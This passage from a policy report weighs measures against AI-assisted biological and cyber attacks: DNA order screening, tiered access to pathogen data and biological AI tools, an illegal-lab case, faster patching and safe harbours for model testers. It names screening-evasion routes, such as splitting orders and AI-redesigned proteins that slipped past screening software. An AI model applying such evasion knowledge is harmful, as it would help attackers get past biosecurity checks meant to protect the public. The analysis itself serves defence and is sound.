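None of this binds a private person who buys DNA with their own money. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for it. NTI wants Congress to cover every supplier by combining two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. S. 3741 would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Major American suppliers support legislation, as do the scientists and former White House officials who signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). A California bill, AB 1864, would set similar rules within the state.

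Screening in Britain is voluntary, under guidance from October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, but no binding EU rule appears to be in force yet. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread anyway, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

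### How much gets through

Before the new policy, screening was easy to evade. In a test published in 2024 and approved by the FBI, Kevin Esvelt of MIT and two colleagues ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

AI can also disguise a sequence by redesigning it. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins got past several screening programs. After developers updated the programs, they caught on average about 97% of the redesigns most likely to work. The researchers judged the redesigns on a computer and didn't make the proteins, so it isn't clear how many of those the programs missed would have been dangerous.

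*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) describes other gaps in the new policy, drawing on interviews in the journal *Science*. Esvelt warns that someone could split an order into pieces too short to need screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules for benchtop machines don't cover those already in use, and that there are ways to modify a pathogen without ordering its DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to test the screening software, will get enough money.

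Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, give targets for 2030 from Sentinel Bio, which funds this kind of work. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to suppliers that screen, then:

0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of suppliers would catch a dangerous order

A buyer who picked a supplier at random would get the order through 28% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers didn't screen would succeed much more often. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep that information from buyers. Under the new American policy, a flagged order can also lead to an FBI report, so a buyer who fails may face more than a refusal.

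### Dangerous data and biological AI tools

Some AI models work with biological sequences instead of text and could help an expert design a more dangerous virus. Developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left some viral data out of training and found that the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans made it better at predicting unseen viral sequences and variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. Filtering an open-weight model's training data therefore offers less protection if anyone can download the missing data.

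Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling the data in five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is nearly all biology | No restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses of animals, plants and related organisms | Managed access with logs |
| 2 | How animal viruses jump between species or avoid detection | Verified identity |
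| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | Screening of users in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only checked results. An independent Pathogen Data Board would set the rules, and researchers could appeal its decisions. The rules would cover only new data, so they would not affect existing public virus databases. The scheme assumes that the most dangerous abilities require laboratory measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, and that the levels would need revising if such models improve enough.

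In a related proposal from NTI, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort the tools themselves into four risk levels. They would openly release only the tools at the lowest level and prefer hosted services for the rest. Google DeepMind already does part of this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Anyone can use a version of it through a hosted service, but the company gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users.

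Both proposals involve checking individuals, but only those who ask for the riskiest data or tools. A hobbyist who runs a chatbot would not be checked, but an amateur biologist might struggle to get access, because showing legitimacy often depends on having an employer. GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes, already requires an institutional email address. Carter and Butchello say the criteria should let in anyone with a legitimate use, which would mean finding another way to vouch for people who work alone.

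### The laboratory in a Las Vegas house

Working with real pathogens takes refrigerators, equipment and waste disposal, which other people may notice. In one case in California and Nevada, officials noticed once and then missed the rest for years.

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code-enforcement officer in Reedley, California, followed a bad smell and a garden hose into a supposedly vacant warehouse. She found vials labelled "HIV" and "Malaria", a refrigerator labelled "Ebola", about 1,000 mice and workers packing pregnancy tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026). Federal agents arrested the operator, Jia Bei Zhu, in October 2023 on charges concerning his test kits and false statements, not the laboratory.

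Some of the material had gone to Las Vegas. In late 2023 somebody moved it from another address there to a house on Sugar Springs Drive, according to *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (SNCTC, 2026), a presentation by southern Nevada's counter-terrorism centre. The property manager rented out rooms in the house on Airbnb and kept the garage locked. A cleaner who got into the garage in April 2025 saw refrigerators, laboratory equipment and beakers of reddish liquid. *Housecleaner said multiple illnesses tied to Las Vegas house* (Pezenik, 2026) reports that she told police she and a handyman became "deathly ill" afterwards. She didn't contact the authorities until January 2026, and they searched the house on 31 January.

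Investigators took 1,266 samples. In March the FBI said most of what it found was consistent with parts for medical test kits, and that the influenza samples were old and not engineered, according to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*. SNCTC records that only 15 items had been tested, and the FBI said many materials had decayed too much to identify with certainty. Nobody has shown that the garage contained a weapon, or that it didn't contain other pathogens.

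The authorities already had enough information to find the house. Zhu had listed it as collateral for bail, and it belonged to a company registered under one of his aliases. He had more than 460 phone calls with the property manager in one year while in custody. Reedley's city manager said anyone doing a Google records search could have made the connection, according to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026).

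The Reedley case didn't lead there partly because no agency took charge of finding out what Zhu had and where it all was. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent two days at the warehouse, listed pathogens without testing the vials and left local officials to remove the material and recover $350,000 in costs. Prosecutors concentrated on fraud, which they could prove without tracing other laboratory material. SNCTC lists a lack of legislation and clear authority to investigate among its lessons from the case.

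Zhu's business also fell outside most federal oversight. *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) explains that enforceable rules covered only the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax, and that most other policies applied only to federally funded research. A new federal policy replaced some of those rules in July 2026, but storing old vials in a garage is not among its targets. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes those targets as dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful, and certain international research.

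DNA screening would probably not have helped, since Howell says Zhu and his associates bought pathogens from accredited American suppliers. Checks on those buyers might have exposed him earlier. After Reedley, investigators could have looked up his properties and sought warrants where the evidence justified them. In Congress, H.R. 5747 would create a federal team to respond to suspicious high-containment laboratories, and H.R. 3099 would train and equip local officials to recognise public-health threats. Both bills had gone to a subcommittee by February 2026.

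Howell suggests that the two laboratories could have been test sites for AI-enabled biological weapons, but gives no evidence that Zhu used AI and accepts that he may be an ordinary criminal. A court convicted Zhu of fraud in 2026, and he was still awaiting sentencing in late October, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). The property manager faced a state charge over hazardous waste and a federal gun charge, which prosecutors dropped (MCAC's *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation*).

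### Patching before open models catch up

Hacking has no physical step like buying DNA, so the best opportunity is to fix software flaws before attackers can use them. UK AISI estimates that closed models are four to seven months ahead of open ones in cyber ability. If defenders get the best closed models first, they can use that time to search their own software for flaws.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to large technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software, instead of releasing it to the public. It promised these defenders up to $100 million in usage credits under the scheme, called Project Glasswing. Z.ai gave defenders only two weeks with GLM-5.3.

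Finding a flaw is only the first step, because somebody has to write a patch and the owner of each machine has to install it. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, usually gives them 90 days to produce a fix. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in devices such as firewalls, and had fully fixed only about 54% of them over the year. Together:

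90 + 32 = 122 days, or four months

That takes up the whole lag at the low end of the estimate and still leaves many machines unpatched. Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, and AI makes that comparison quicker. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals about two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

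Early access therefore helps most where one company can update everyone automatically, as with a web browser or a phone, and least with old routers and hospital equipment that no longer get updates. Software companies pay for writing patches, owners pay for testing and installing them, and volunteers do much of the work on open-source programs. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will shift some of this cost to manufacturers from December 2027, when they must start providing security updates, usually for at least five years. Patching won't stop a convincing phishing email, which can fool people even if their software is up to date.

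### Helping honest researchers

A careful hobbyist can cheaply prevent most accidents with an agent by running it in a virtual machine (a simulated computer that can't reach the owner's files), giving it no real passwords, and either blocking its internet access or limiting it to a few approved addresses. UK AISI gives away Inspect, a testing tool that can run a model's commands in an isolated environment. Inspect takes some technical skill to use. Professional researchers use it widely, but there seem to be no figures for home use. Governments could write a plain guide for hobbyists at little cost.

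A legal safe harbour protects people from punishment for honest testing if they follow certain rules. American security researchers have had a limited one since 2022, when the Justice Department directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. The policy doesn't stop state prosecutors or private lawsuits, and it probably wouldn't cover an AI agent that got into a stranger's computer during an unrelated experiment. Its use is hard to measure because nobody brings a case when it works.

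In 2024 more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies not to ban or sue people who test their models in good faith. Such a promise wouldn't help people who use local models, because they have no account to lose. In Britain, they need protection from criminal law instead, but ministers can authorise only organisations, not individuals, to test whether image models produce abuse images. Parliament could protect hobbyists who test text models for dangerous answers, as long as they keep the answers private and report serious findings. Some criminals would claim to be researchers, but test logs could help expose them.

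Where a hobbyist should report a dangerous finding depends on what it is. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of software flaws to the companies concerned, and security researchers have used it for decades. People often report model flaws to the developer. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for undiscovered problems in the smaller of its two open-weight models, which fits on a gaming graphics card, so people could take part from home.

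Biology has no equally obvious reporting channel. The FBI has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office, and in the early 2010s its agents met amateur biologists and encouraged them to report anything worrying. The bureau doesn't seem to publish how many reports came in. A hobbyist whose model has just produced instructions for growing a virus may hesitate to call the FBI, and a safe harbour would make that call easier.

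Companies could also give home researchers a reason to choose a closed model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, lets individuals as well as companies verify their identity and get more help with defensive security work. This suits researchers who want a stronger model and don't mind the company seeing their prompts, but not those who need to look inside the model.

Victims who can trace harm to a careless hobbyist's agent can already sue for negligence, which gives people another reason to isolate their agents. But a lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone planning a deliberate attack, and few hobbyists could pay for a day's outage at a hospital. Governments make drivers carry insurance for a similar reason, but enforcing the same rule on people who run agents at home would require knowing who they are.

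### How the measures compare

| Measure | Risk it could reduce | Main costs | What it asks of a home user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Biological attacks that need made-to-order DNA | Suppliers' staff, delayed orders | Identification when buying DNA |
| Controlling pathogen data and tools | Expert design of worse viruses | Secure computers, slower research | Nothing, unless they study viruses |
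| Pursuing illegal laboratories | Leaks and misuse of stored pathogens | Investigators, testing, clean-up | Nothing, unless they keep pathogens |
| Faster patching | Hacking through known flaws | Staff time at software companies and their customers | Installing updates |
| Early access for defenders | Hacking through newly found flaws | AI companies' computing power | Waiting for the newest closed models |
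| Guidance, safe harbours and reporting | Accidents and unreported dangers | Small, plus some false claims of research | Nothing compulsory |
| Liability | Careless accidents | Lawsuits and damages | Paying for damage they cause |

Compulsory DNA screening looks like the best value. It addresses the harm that could kill the most people, the largest American suppliers already want it, and most home users will never order DNA. Its main weakness in America is that the new policy doesn't cover private buyers, which Congress could fix without interfering with anyone's computer. Patching costs far more in total but reduces a much more common harm, and organisations would need to do it even without open-weight models. The help for honest researchers would prevent fewer deaths than either, but it costs so little that even a small benefit would justify it.

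### Would a more capable model get around all this?

A good enough model might teach a novice to disguise a DNA order, get a pathogen without ordering DNA, or find software flaws faster than anyone can patch them. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes how researchers have already used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. If models keep improving, any single safeguard may eventually fail.

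RAND's answer is to use several layers of defence. As an invented example, suppose an attacker must get past three checks, and each stops 70% of attempts. If the checks fail independently, the share that gets past all three is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

The objection is strongest against that assumption of independence, because one capable model could help the same person past every check. But an attacker who knows how to evade the checks still has to deceive a supplier, keep cells alive and avoid making the neighbours ill, and each attempt gives somebody a chance to notice. Defenders can use better models too, as the developers of the screening programs did to recognise redesigned proteins.

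This reply is weaker for hacking, where a model can carry out the whole attack itself, and it would also weaken for biology if automated laboratories took orders from anyone online. Governments could then require those laboratories to check their customers, as DNA suppliers do. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would save lives regardless of how an attacker made the pathogen, and in natural outbreaks too.
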